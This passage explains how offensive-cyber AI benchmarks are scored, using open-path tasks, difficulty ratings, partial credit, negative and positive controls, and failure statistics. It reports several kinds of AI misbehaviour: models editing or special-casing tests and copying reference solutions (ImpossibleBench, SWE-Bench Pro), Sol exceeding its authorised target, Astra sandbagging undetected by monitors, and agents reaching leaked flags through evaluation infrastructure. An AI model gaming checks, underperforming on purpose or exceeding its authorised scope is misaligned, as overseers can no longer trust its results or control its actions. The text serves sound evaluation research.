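The overlap between two models' successes can be used to estimate how many tasks are solvable. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking the fish from one catch and counting how many of them turn up in the next. Suppose model B solved 8 of the 20 tasks, including 4 of the 6 that model A solved, which makes the first total of 10. A solved half of B's tasks, so if their successes were independent, A's 6 tasks would be about half of all solvable tasks, and there would be about 12. The later total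 of 15 shows that this estimate was too low. Such estimates are usually too low because two models tend to solve the same easy tasks.

Comparing models by the number of tasks they solved is safer than comparing them by the number they failed. B solved 8 of the 20 tasks and A solved 6, so B solved a third more, however many of the tasks are impossible. A's 14 failures are only slightly more than B's 12, but if only 10 of the tasks can be solved, A missed twice as many solvable tasks as B (4 versus 2).

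### How FrontierCyber scores an open-path task

Irregular published the design of FrontierCyber in June 2026. One of its challenges uses a real phone. The agent controls an app that has asked the user for no special permissions, and it must copy a file out of the phone's Downloads folder. The evaluation works as follows:

1. The evaluators set up the environment, in this case the phone with its software version and installed apps. Details matter because a single default app can create or remove a path.
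2. They fix the objective and hide a flag.
3. They fix the configuration, so that every model starts from the same position with the same tools and budget.
4. They predict how difficult the challenge is and assign it to one of four bands: Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite.
5. They place markers in the system that reveal partial progress.
6. After the run, automated checks look for the flag, and experts review how far the agent got and what techniques it used.
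7. They compare predicted difficulty with actual results across the whole suite, and date the results.

The prediction in step 4 uses facts about the target, such as its programming language, how much security research it has attracted, how often people have found flaws in it, and how strong its defences are. For a phone, the evaluators start from the most similar ordinary software and adjust the score for the device. Many of the properties that make a path hard to find also make it less likely that one exists. A challenge can therefore be in the Elite band because its path is very hard to find or because no path exists.

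A phone's browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are installed, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name as a marker. If that name appears in a model's reasoning during a browser challenge, the model has probably got past the browser's restrictions, even if it never reaches the flag. Irregular gives separate credit for such progress, for finding a real flaw, and for building part of an exploit. An AI scoring agent helps the experts read the logs, but only evidence from the system itself can confirm a full success.

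The company doesn't draw conclusions from single challenges because, as Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* explains, the predicted difficulty may be wrong and a run may depend on one lucky path. Some of these errors should cancel out across a large and varied suite.

The date matters because real software changes. In one challenge in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Sol had to run code outside a sandbox. The sandbox's developers had added a fix to their public code 55 minutes before the test began. Sol found the fix, recognised that the installed version probably still had the flaw, and reached the flag five hours after the fix appeared. Four days later, the developers released a fixed version, which an evaluator using the latest release would have installed from then on.

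Irregular calls a fixed version of the benchmark a snapshot. The software in a snapshot stays the same, but its flaws may become public over time, so Irregular considers two results comparable only if they come from the same snapshot and the same time. A model run in September may find a published description of a flaw that a model run in June had to discover.

### What the difficulty bands predicted

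Irregular reports these results for two OpenAI models on the same snapshot:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

Astra solved about two and a half times as many challenges as Sol, and this ratio doesn't depend on how many of the 226 are impossible. The difficulty bands are harder to interpret, because Sol solved about the same share of Easy and Medium challenges and a slightly larger share of Hard ones. The first three bands therefore predicted almost nothing about Sol's success rate.

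The differences between Sol's scores in those bands are too small to matter. In an earlier test, Sol attempted 44 Easy, 77 Medium and 67 Hard challenges, according to OpenAI's safety report on the GPT-5.6 models. If the Easy band was still about that size, solving one more Easy challenge would have put Sol's Easy score above its Medium score.

Astra's results rule out impossible challenges as the main explanation for this flat pattern. If most of the Easy challenges had no path, any model would score badly on them, however easy the rest were. But Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, so at least that share had a path, and Sol must have failed solvable challenges that made up at least 49% of the band.

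Astra also did twice as well on Easy challenges as on Medium ones, so the Easy label carries some information. But Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. With bands of the earlier sizes, chance would produce a gap of nine points or more about one time in four. Different shares of impossible challenges could also produce it. If half the Medium challenges and 65% of the Hard ones were solvable, and Astra solved 60% of the solvable challenges in each band, it would score exactly 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard.

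This is a problem for Irregular's aim of finding the highest difficulty level a model can reach. Sol solved about one in six Hard challenges and one in seven Easy ones, so its results don't identify such a level.

Sol's own score also rose between tests, from 10% (19 of 197 challenges) in the earlier test to 15% in the comparison with Astra. The largest rise was in the Hard band, from 6% (4 of 67) to 17%. Irregular may have changed the challenges, some flaws may have become public, or Sol may have had better supporting software. The last explanation is less likely, because better software should also have raised Sol's average scores on Irregular's atomic challenges, and those fell slightly, for example from 98% to 94% on network attacks.

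Irregular is reporting on its own benchmark, and it worked with OpenAI on the evaluation. Its report on Astra omits the number of challenges in each band, the number of runs and the budgets. The number of runs could matter a great deal if one success counts as solving a challenge. A model with a 10% chance of solving a challenge in one run has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten runs.

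The report also doesn't give separate results for the two kinds of challenge in FrontierCyber. Some require the agent to discover a new flaw, while others test whether it can exploit a known flaw in old software. A path is more likely to exist when the flaw is known, so separate results would show how serious the denominator problem is. Irregular promised a fuller report when it launched the benchmark. It withholds technical details of the new flaws because some may still be present in systems in use. This is a good reason, but without those details outsiders can't check how difficult the solved challenges were.

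### Rating difficulty when the solution is known

Irregular already had a method for rating difficulty, called SOLVE, but it works only for tasks with a known solution. For a task in which the agent must find and exploit a flaw in a program, an evaluator rates four things from 0 to 10: how hard the code is to understand, how hard the flaw is to find, how hard it is to exploit, and how much specialist knowledge the task requires. The overall score is close to the highest of the four ratings, because one very difficult part is enough to make a task difficult. A score below 4 means a newcomer to security research could usually solve the task, and a score of 9 or more means it usually takes top-level skills.

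To test the method, Irregular rated 16 challenges from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian competition with 2,073 registered teams. The ratings accounted for 83% of the variation in how many teams solved each challenge, measured on a logarithmic scale, and 72% of the variation in how soon the first team solved it. Each of these measures accounted for only 88% of the variation in the other, so the ratings did about as well as one could hope. The sample was small, however, and Irregular chose the challenges itself.

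One of the 16 challenges went unsolved during the competition. Irregular could still rate it, because its author had written a solution. Irregular could not have rated an open-path task, and it excludes any task that depends on a flaw the evaluator doesn't know about, because the evaluator can't judge how hard that flaw is to find.

SOLVE+ extends the method to whole attacks. The authors of a scenario divide it into steps before testing any model and rate each step for five capabilities, such as exploit development and avoiding detection. If the ratings for one step are *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, the step's score is

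ln(exp(*c*₁) + … + exp(*c*ₙ) − (*n* − 1)).

The highest rating has the most influence, and the others add a little. In Irregular's example, a step rated 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for avoiding detection scores 3.2. The formula's last term ensures that capabilities rated zero add nothing. The same formula combines the steps into a total, and the authors then add as many as two points for planning and coordination.

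Irregular applied SOLVE+ to a ten-step scenario based on publicly reported methods of APT29, a hacking group that many attribute to Russian intelligence. The hardest step, moving to a second computer with stolen login details, scored 3.4. The other steps added about 1.2 and coordination added another 0.8, for a final score of 5.4. The whole attack is therefore of medium difficulty, although each step is easy.

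SOLVE+ depends on a known path even more than SOLVE does, because evaluators have no steps to rate without one. They can rate an open-path task after a model has solved it, but the rating describes only the path the model took. An easier path may exist, so the rating is an upper limit on the task's difficulty. For tasks that no model has solved, evaluators still have only the prediction.

Ratings based on known solutions seem to have predicted results better than FrontierCyber's bands did for Sol. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes steady improvement on easy and medium tasks over 18 months. On tasks built to rate as hard under SOLVE, success stayed near zero until mid-2025, then rose to about 60% by late autumn. These figures are averages across several models that used different supporting software, so the comparison is rough. But the models did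 take longer to succeed on the hard tasks, as a good difficulty scale should predict.

Even a good rating of how hard a task is for people may not apply to AI. SOLVE+ measures difficulty for humans, and Irregular says it is unclear whether difficulty is similar for models. Some tasks that take a person a long time may be easy for a model that can read 50,000 lines of code in minutes.

### Partial credit on an unexpected route

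Partial credit is simple to measure when the evaluators know the path. For Cybench, Zhang and colleagues measure it as the fraction of a puzzle's subtasks that the agent solves. On an open-path task, evaluators would have to guess the subtasks, and the agent might take a different path.

Suppose the scorer for the three-machine network gives one point for each of the six planned steps. One agent examines the web server, takes it over, finds the staff password, logs in to the file server and gets stuck there. It receives four points. Another agent examines and takes over the web server, then finds a direct connection to the database server that the builders had overlooked. It guesses the password of a forgotten account and can read every customer record except the one with the flag. This agent came closer to the objective, but it receives only two points because the scorer counts only the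 planned steps.

This could have happened on Zero Energy. AISI gave the agents a single objective. If it had also awarded a point for taking over an external machine, as the design intended, agents that bypassed those machines through the faulty router would have missed that point even though they achieved the objective.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by marking outcomes instead of steps. If the builders put a fictitious customer with a unique name in the database, the scorer can detect that an agent has read the records, however it reached them. FrontierCyber's uniquely named app works the same way. Such markers still capture only the kinds of progress evaluators anticipated. The app's name also has to appear in the model's reasoning, so a model that obtained the list of apps without mentioning the name might get no credit.

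ExploitBench and ExploitGym both test whether a model can exploit known flaws, but only ExploitBench gives partial credit. It has 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and checks for 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker wants. Many of these, such as reading and writing arbitrary memory, are useful for more than one route of attack. In ExploitGym, according to OpenAI, an AI judge must also confirm that the agent exploited the intended flaw, so an agent that breaks in through a different one fails. This rule makes sense for testing whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, but it can't be applied to an open-path task, which has no intended flaw.

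A weakness of ExploitBench's score is that it shows how far a model can get but not how reliably. It combines the capabilities that a model showed across five runs, so a model that succeeds once and fails four times gets the same score as one that succeeds every time.

### Comparing the scoring rules

Impossible tasks affect the five common scoring rules in different ways:

| Rule | What it rewards | How it can mislead | Does it survive impossible tasks? |
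|---|---|---|---|
| Success count | Reaching the objective | Treats major and minor successes alike | The count does; the pass rate does not |
| Milestones | Getting part of the way | Misses progress on unexpected routes | Partly: early points may be available, but the maximum is unknown |
| Difficulty-weighted score | Solving tasks rated as hard | Depends on possibly wrong ratings | The points do; the percentage does not |
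| Pooled denominator | Solving tasks that some model has solved | Changes when other models are tested | Yes, but it also excludes solvable tasks that no model has solved |
| Cost or time to first success | Fast and cheap attacks | Can favour models that solve only easy tasks | No: an impossible task has no first success |

Counting successes requires the fewest assumptions, but it gives equal weight to very different results. On FrontierCyber, Astra found a way to alter text messages that its app had permission only to read, and it also found a flaw in a database system that let it run commands on the server. Each would count as one success. So would a successful attack in a browser challenge where Irregular had switched off part of the browser's sandbox, although that attack would not have fully compromised an ordinary browser.

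A count also doesn't show how a model found the answer. Irregular tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on open-source code in which it had planted flaws. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. A model that remembers the original code can look for what Irregular changed. Memory gave an early clue in some runs but only supported what the model had already found in others, so its effect on the score is smaller than 80%. Open-path tasks avoid this shortcut because nobody has altered the code.

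Difficulty weights can make the denominator problem worse. If Easy challenges were worth one point, Medium two, Hard three and Elite four, Sol would have earned 37 of 435 points in the earlier FrontierCyber test. The nine Elite challenges made up less than 5% of the suite but would account for 8% of the points. If the hardest band contains the largest number of impossible challenges, the weights give each of those challenges the most influence on the percentage.

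A pooled denominator favours the best model because that model's own successes make up much of it. Irregular doesn't say how many of Sol's 34 successes Astra repeated. If Astra repeated all of them, 86 challenges are known to have a path, and Astra scores 100% and Sol 40%. If it repeated none, 120 challenges are known to have one, and Astra scores 72% and Sol 28%. Publishing the results for each challenge would show the overlap and let readers recalculate the scores whenever a new model found another path.

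Cost can be misleading even when the evaluators measure it correctly. Suppose model A solves 6 of the 20 tasks at $50 each, and model B solves the same 6 at the same price plus 4 harder ones at $300 each. B's average cost per success is $150, three times A's, although B is at least as good on every task. If the evaluators also include failed attempts, at $400 each, the average cost per success is $983 for A and $550 for B. B then looks better, but both figures include money spent on tasks that may be impossible.

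Irregular reports that Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than Sol's at the same price per token. Astra solved many more challenges, which would have raised its average cost if the additional ones were harder. The saving is therefore probably real, though Irregular gives no amounts.

Other evaluators measure difficulty by the time human experts need. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study with 291 tasks and ten security professionals. The study estimated the length of task, in expert time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. For OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, this was 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. The method needs a human time for each task, so evaluators can't apply it directly to tasks nobody has solved. It also stops working when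 models solve almost everything. Help Net Security reports that without its token limit, AISI could not have calculated reliable estimates for the best models.

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by plotting how many tasks a model has solved at each level of spending, which doesn't require a cost for tasks the model never solves. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau on two of AISI's ranges with a planted path. A plateau below the maximum on those ranges would mean that the model had reached its own limit, because the rest of the path exists. On open-path tasks, a plateau could also mean that the model had solved every task that has a solution.

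## What do negative controls add to a cyber evaluation?

All of these scoring rules assume that a recorded success is genuine. Evaluators can test this by including targets they believe have no attack path. If an agent scores a success on one of these targets, or reports that it got in, the evaluators need to find out why.

Such a target is a negative control, a term from experimental science. A laboratory that tests river water for bacteria may also prepare a dish with sterile water and handle it the same way. If bacteria grow in that dish, it was contaminated, and the river results are unreliable until the laboratory finds the source.

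### Four kinds of control

A patched twin is a copy of a vulnerable target in which the builders have closed the known path and changed nothing else. For the three-machine network, they could install the missing patch on the web server. If agents reach the flag as often on the twin as on the original, their successes on the original did not depend on the flaw the task was meant to test.

One kind of negative control is a target with no planted or known weakness, such as an ordinary, fully patched server. Testing an agent on such targets shows how readily it reports weaknesses that don't exist. Benchmark builders can collect many of them easily, but without a vulnerable version of each target for comparison, they learn less about what misled the agent.

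Evaluators can also test the scorer by running an agent that takes no action and submits an empty answer. If the scorer checks whether the answer appears anywhere in the stored flag, rather than whether the two are identical, this agent would pass, because most programming languages treat an empty string as part of every other string. Similarly, if the objective is to crash a web application and the application never started, a scorer that only checks whether the application is offline will credit the agent with an attack.

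Finally, builders can make a task impossible by removing the objective. They could give the scorer a random flag and never put it on any machine on the network, so that even an intruder with full control of the network could not read it there. As long as the agent can't access the scorer, the builders know that the flag is out of reach, whereas with a patched twin they only believe it is.

### When success requires a flag

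Nobody can realistically guess a flag of thirty random characters, so a recorded success on a control has three likely explanations:

- The flag leaked, for instance because the builders left a copy in a log file or the agent broke into the evaluation software.
- The scorer is faulty and accepted a wrong answer.
- The target has a path that nobody knew of.

If the evaluation records a success when the flag is not on any machine in the network, an unknown path through the network can't explain it. Either the flag leaked or the scorer is faulty.

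To detect leaks, Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest canaries, which are hidden random values that an honest agent has no reason to see. The builders might store one next to the scorer's list of flags. If an agent's output contains the canary, the agent has reached infrastructure that should have been closed to it, and evaluators should distrust its score. An agent that reads the canary but never repeats it would escape detection.

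Abdelnabi and colleagues also argue that the test environment must be more secure than the target. This is especially demanding for negative controls, where attacking the evaluation software may be the only way left to reach the flag.

Controls can also show that a barrier inside the network doesn't work. If AISI had run a version of Zero Energy with the external machines switched off, any agent that still reached the internal servers would have exposed the faulty router. But a weaker agent might never have tried disguising its traffic, and the control would then have missed the fault.

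### Proofs of concept and patched versions

In tests on single programs, the agent often submits a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw. The negative control is the same program with the developers' own fix applied, as in CyberGym, so it takes little extra work to create.

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEC-bench*, applied a similar rule to the benchmark's own material. They assembled 200 real vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs and used a sanitizer, a tool that monitors a program's use of memory and reports errors. They accepted a patch as correct only if three conditions held:

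1. The proof of concept triggers the sanitizer on the vulnerable version.
2. The patch can be applied to that version.
3. The same proof of concept no longer triggers the sanitizer on the patched version.

The check exposed 17 faulty entries, which the researchers corrected by choosing a different starting version of the code.

The third condition matters because a crash may have nothing to do with the flaw. If an agent's own faulty testing program crashes, it will crash with both the vulnerable and patched versions of the target, so a scorer that also tests the patched version will not give the agent credit.

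*CyberGym-E2E* (2026) also requires the agent to write the patch. The agent's proof of concept must crash the original program but not the patched one, and the patched program must still pass its existing tests. Without those tests, an agent could succeed by deleting the vulnerable feature.

A patched program used as a negative control may still be vulnerable. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchBench* that evaluations often test a patch only with the supplied proof of concept. The patch might block that input but leave the flaw open to a slightly different one. Evaluators would then count an agent's correct report of the remaining flaw as a false positive.

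### When the agent writes a report

Some tests ask an agent for a written report on how an attacker could get in, with no flag to prove that the report is right. In these tests, negative controls measure how often the agent claims a path that doesn't exist.

Suppose evaluators give two agents 20 vulnerable and 20 closed targets. Agent A claims a path in 14 of the vulnerable targets and none of the closed ones. Agent B claims 16 and 6. On the vulnerable targets alone, B looks better. But suppose a company then uses both agents on 1,000 networks, of which one in ten has a path:

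| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims on 20 vulnerable targets | 14 (70%) | 16 (80%) |
| Claims on 20 closed targets | 0 (0%) | 6 (30%) |
| Expected true claims in 1,000 networks | 70 | 80 |
| Expected false claims in 1,000 networks | 0 | 270 |
| Share of claims that are true | 100% | 23% |

If a share *r* of networks has a path, and the agent claims to find a path in a share *s* of these vulnerable networks and a share *f* of closed ones, the share of its claims that are true is *rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*). In the test, where half the targets were vulnerable, 16 of B's 22 claims (73%) were true. The company's networks are mostly closed, so B has far more opportunities to make false claims.

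B's lead on the vulnerable targets may also come from invented paths. Suppose B invents a path in 30% of the networks where it finds no real one, whether they are vulnerable or closed. It would then claim a path in 80% of vulnerable networks while finding the real one in only 71%, about the same as A's 70%. Evaluators can check this by comparing each claimed path with the real one.

A's record is also less certain than it looks. An agent that makes false claims on 14% of closed networks has about a 5% chance of making none in 20. If A's rate were 14%, only about 36% of its claims in the company's networks would be true.

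*Patch2Vuln* (David and Gervais, 2026) included controls in a real test of this kind. David and Gervais gave an agent the old and new versions of Linux software packages and asked it to identify the security flaw that the update had repaired. The agent had only the compiled programs, with no source code, security notices or internet access. Of the 25 updates, 20 repaired security flaws and five were controls. The agent located the repaired code in 10 of the 20 and named the right type of flaw in 11. It answered "unknown" for all five controls, which David and Gervais count as correct rejections.

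Two of the rejections were easy because the old and new programs were identical. The other three controls contained only maintenance changes, but they were harder to reject because those changes affected 1,050 functions, including 727 in the image library WebP. Five controls is a very small sample, though. An agent that makes false claims on 45% of controls would have about a 5% chance of making none in five.

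"Unknown" is also a weaker answer than a finding that the update fixed no flaw. The agent gave the same answer for a real security update to libarchive, a software library for compressed files, where it had found the right functions but could not make the old and new versions behave differently. An agent that always answered "unknown" would pass every control, so evaluators have to read the control results together with the results on vulnerable targets.

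When a test uses planted flaws, the detection rate doesn't show how many of the other reported flaws are real. *SkillSecurer* (2026) presents a tool that examines skills, which are packages of instructions for AI agents, for flaws that let attackers insert their own commands. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each found at least 99% of the planted flaws, but they also reported 58, 28 and 188 others respectively. On a separate set of skills that were probably harmless, three experts reviewed every finding and decided by majority vote whether it was a real flaw.

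### How agents behave on impossible tasks

The best-known experiment with deliberately impossible tasks is *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which altered the tests in two coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written task. One variant changed a single expected result, for example from 2 to 3, and the other kept the correct test and added one that conflicted with it. The researchers told the models to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop if the tests were wrong. A model could therefore pass only by breaking its instructions, for instance by editing the tests or writing code that recognised a test and returned the expected result.

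On tasks based on SWE-bench, which uses real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with one changed result and 54% of those with conflicting tests. On short programming problems from LiveCodeBench, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one changed result. These figures count passed tests, so they don't show how often the model told a user it had succeeded.

The researchers also checked that each altered SWE-bench task was impossible by running the original correct solution and an empty one against it. They removed the tasks that either solution passed, which were 8.8% of those with one changed result and 3.4% of those with conflicting tests.

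The instructions strongly affected how often models cheated. On the LiveCodeBench tasks with conflicting tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under one of the looser prompts and 1% under the strictest. Letting models stop and ask for human help also reduced cheating. On the SWE-bench tasks with conflicting tests, it cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and that of OpenAI's o3 from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Evaluators should therefore publish a model's cheating rate together with the instructions it was given.

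More recent models differ widely in how often they cheat. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu et al., 2026) examined 3,810 successful runs on ordinary tasks, not ones made impossible. On the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, it confirmed cheating on 68% of the passed tasks it compared for GPT-5.6 Sol and on none for GPT-6 Astra. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, the figures were 73% and 11%. The agents often found the reference solution in a project's version history. The test conditions varied between models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that cheating does not simply increase with ability.

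In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports a similar drop on cyber tasks. OpenAI designed a test with difficult or impossible tasks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without the safeguards of the public version, Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This is OpenAI's own result on its own test, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, partly because models may recognise that they are being tested. In the same month, AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models.

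### Objections to using controls

Without a proof or a physical disconnection, evaluators cannot be certain that a realistic network has no path, so a target's status as a control is provisional. Suppose one of the 20 closed targets has an unknown path and one of B's six claims describes it correctly. B then has 17 true claims on 21 vulnerable targets and 5 false ones on 19 closed targets, and the share of its claims that would be true in the company's networks rises from 23% to about 25%. This correction is small, but it would be large for an agent with only one or two apparent false claims. Experts should therefore review claims about controls before anyone counts them as false.

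Cost is a more serious problem for long attacks. An agent can stop when it reaches the flag, but on a control it may keep going until its budget runs out. At roughly the price per token of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, a run of 100 million tokens would cost about $230, and 20 controls would cost about $4,600. To show with 95% confidence that an agent makes false claims on fewer than 1% of closed targets, evaluators would need about 300 controls with no false claims, which would cost about $69,000. The controls would need to be different from each other, because an agent that repeats one control might misread the same harmless feature each time.

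It therefore makes sense to measure false claims mainly on short tasks and to use a few large closed networks to look for leaks and scorer faults. Controls are less necessary when every report includes commands that evaluators can replay, since the replay exposes a false claim. But replaying hundreds of reports takes time, and a company may not want anyone to try a risky attack on a system in use.

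Impossible tasks may also lead agents to cheat or leave the authorised target. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that every model it checked for cheating in its cyber evaluations sometimes attempted it. One of the starkest cases occurred on a task that was accidentally impossible. Repeated failure may make cheating more likely. On the SWE-bench tasks with conflicting tests, Zhong and colleagues found that allowing several submissions, with feedback after each failure, raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

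Evaluators can reduce the danger by isolating the test and letting the agent end a run by reporting that it found no path. They should offer this option on every task, because offering it only on the controls would reveal them. The option might make agents give up too early on solvable targets. Zhong and colleagues found only a small loss on ordinary coding tasks, but an attack that takes 15 hours gives an agent many more chances to quit.

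### Where controls belong in a suite

The cheapest controls should run most often, and those most likely to provoke cheating should run separately:

| When | Control | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| After every change to a task | An agent that does nothing | A score of zero |
| After every change to a task | The solution script on the patched twin | The script fails |
| During each model's test | Patched twins and targets with nothing to find, mixed with ordinary tasks | No flags and few or no false claims |
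| In a separate, tightly isolated test | Tasks made impossible on purpose | The agent stays within its limits and reports that it found no path |

Evaluators should leave negative controls out of the pass rate, because an agent that correctly finds no attack path would otherwise score lower. They should also make sure agents can't recognise a control. If only the patched controls run the latest version of the web server, an agent could learn to report "no path" whenever it sees that version.

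When an agent breaks into a control, evaluators can work out why as follows:

1. They save the logs and a copy of the machines, and hold back results from other tasks that use the same scorer or infrastructure.
2. They submit a wrong flag. If the scorer accepts it, the scorer is faulty.
3. They rebuild the target with a new flag and replay the agent's commands. If the commands produce the new flag, the logs should show whether it came from an attack on the target or from the evaluation software. If the agent had the old flag without ever reading it on the target, the flag leaked from somewhere else.
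4. If the agent found a real path, they reclassify the target as solvable, count the success and turn the commands into a solution script. They also review earlier claims about the target, since some that they had counted as false may have been true.
5. If the cause was a leak or a faulty scorer, they repair it and test the repair.

Blocking the route an agent used to reach protected information may not repair the leak. In three repairs that Luo and colleagues describe, the information could still be reached by another route. They therefore replayed the original exploit, checked that honest solutions still passed, ran new agents on the repaired task and examined every new success. No agent reached the protected information after the final repairs.

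Evaluators also have to re-examine earlier successes on ordinary tasks that had the same fault. An agent that read a leaked flag on a control may have done the same on solvable targets, where nobody had reason to question its success.

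## What does it mean when an agent fails to get in?

Failures need explaining as much as suspicious successes do. If an agent fails every run on a target and nobody has verified a path to the objective, there may have been no way in, or the problem may lie with the agent or the test.

### Rival explanations

The table lists six possible causes, roughly in the order in which it makes sense to check them. Several can apply at once.

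| Explanation | How evaluators can check it |
|---|---|
| The environment or the scorer is broken | Run a solution script on a copy with a known path, and pass its answer to the scorer |
| The agent refused or held back | Read the logs, and repeat the runs with a version of the model that has no safeguards |
| The tools or instructions were poor | Repeat the runs with a different framework or prompt |
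| The budget was too small | Extend some of the runs |
| The agent lacks the ability | Have a stronger model or a human expert try under the same conditions |
| No path exists | Search an attack graph, bring in other attackers, or prove that the route is closed |

A faulty scorer can record a success as a failure. Anthropic found such errors in its own Cybench tests and corrected the scores in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report that accompanied the model.

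Refusals are easy to miss because an agent that declines to attack gets the same zero as one that attacks and fails. The Next Web reports that in Booz Allen's tests, one model declined a task because it had no credentials, while a related model tuned for cybersecurity carried out the same task. Refusals can have a large effect on scores. On a biology test of practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a success to calculate an upper limit, the score rose to 90%.

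Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it could do badly on purpose without the monitors noticing. This is evidence of what the model can do under instruction, and OpenAI does not report that the model held back in its cyber tests. But it means that a log of an apparently sincere failure doesn't prove the agent was trying to succeed.

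### Restoring a known weakness

Evaluators can check several of these explanations at once with a positive control, a comparable target with a known path. The most useful control is the same network with one known weakness restored. Suppose they install the missing patch on the web server in the three-machine network, change nothing else, and an agent then fails all ten runs. They make a copy with the old web server software and replay the solution script to confirm that the path works again. They then give the agent ten runs on the copy with the same tools, instructions and budget, without telling it which version it faces.

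If the agent reaches the flag in eight of those runs, the scorer works, the agent is willing to attack, and its tools and budget are good enough for this kind of path. The patch then probably caused the original failures. If the agent fails on the copy too, the original failures are almost no evidence about the patched network, because the agent fails even when there is a way in.

Passing the control shows only that the agent can handle paths about as hard as the restored one. Exploiting a published flaw is much easier than discovering a new one, so an agent can pass and still be unable to find an undiscovered path. Evaluators can make a harder control from a flaw that became public after the model's training data ended. OpenAI already has flaws of this kind. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI suspected that GPT-6 Astra remembered some of the flaws in ExploitBench, so it built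 a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently.

Evaluators should also check how the agent got in. OpenAI reports that in one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw it recalled. If this happened on a positive control, it would show that the agent can break into the target, but not that it can exploit the restored weakness.

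A test by Anthropic suggests that restoring a weakness can even make an agent do worse. Anthropic gave models a collection of crashes in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine and asked them to turn one into a working exploit. Almost every successful run relied on the same two bugs, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better when Anthropic removed them. After reading a few logs, Anthropic suspects that the model had recognised the two bugs as the most promising but could not exploit them, and that without them it explored the others more thoroughly. An agent may therefore fail on a network because it uses up its budget on an attractive dead end, so a good control keeps the dead ends of the original network.

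### How much ten failures show

The control also provides an estimate of *p*, the agent's chance of succeeding in one run if a path exists. Evaluators need this number to interpret the failures. If they initially give a path the probability *π*, and *n* independent runs fail, the probability falls to

*π*(1 − *p*)ⁿ / (*π*(1 − *p*)ⁿ + 1 − *π*).

The table shows the result of ten failures for two starting probabilities:

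| Chance of success per run if a path exists | Starting at 50% | Starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 20% |
| 5% | 37% | 84% |
| 0% | 50% | 90% |

If a target initially has a 50% chance of having a path in, ten straight failures by an agent that would succeed in 30% of runs when there is a path lower that chance to about 3%. An agent that would succeed in only 5% of runs would fail ten times in a row 60% of the time even if there were a path, so its ten failures are weak evidence against one. It would take about 70 failures by this agent to lower the chance to 3%.

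A control with few runs gives only a rough estimate of *p*. If the agent succeeded in 3 of 10 control runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%. If *p* is 7%, ten failures on the original network would still leave a 33% chance that the network has a path.

Success rates can be very low. Anthropic reports that its earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits for the Firefox flaws only twice in several hundred attempts. At a 1% success rate, the chance that ten runs all fail is about 90%, so a ten-run test would usually have missed this ability.

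Evaluators who don't want to choose a starting probability can instead calculate the highest success rate that is still compatible with their failures. The usual 95% upper bound after *n* failures is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The upper bound on the agent's success rate is 26% after 10 failed runs and 22% after 12. To get it below 5%, evaluators need 59 failures with no successes. An agent with a 26% success rate has a 5% chance of failing ten times in a row, and a 95% chance of getting in at least once in the next ten tries. The bound applies only to this agent on this network with this budget. Evaluators can't tell from it whether the true rate is zero or, if it is, whether that is due to the agent or the network.

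### Runs that fail together

Both calculations assume that the runs are independent, but runs by one agent share the same model, tools and gaps in knowledge. Suppose the agent either knows the technique that the path requires, and succeeds in 60% of runs, or doesn't know it and never succeeds. If the two are equally likely, its average success rate is 30%, as in the first row of the table. But ten failures reduce the probability that a path exists from 50% to only 33%, instead of 3%, because the agent may not know the technique. A hundred more failures would leave the figure at 33%. Evaluators would learn more from ten runs with a different model or from a different starting position.

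Repeated runs on one network are also weak evidence about other networks. Suppose an agent fails ten runs on each of 12 company networks. If all 120 runs were independent, the upper bound on its success rate would be 2.5%. If runs on the same network always end the same way, each network's ten runs count as one result, and the bound based on 12 results is 22%. The correct bound lies between the two.

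### Runs that the budget cuts off

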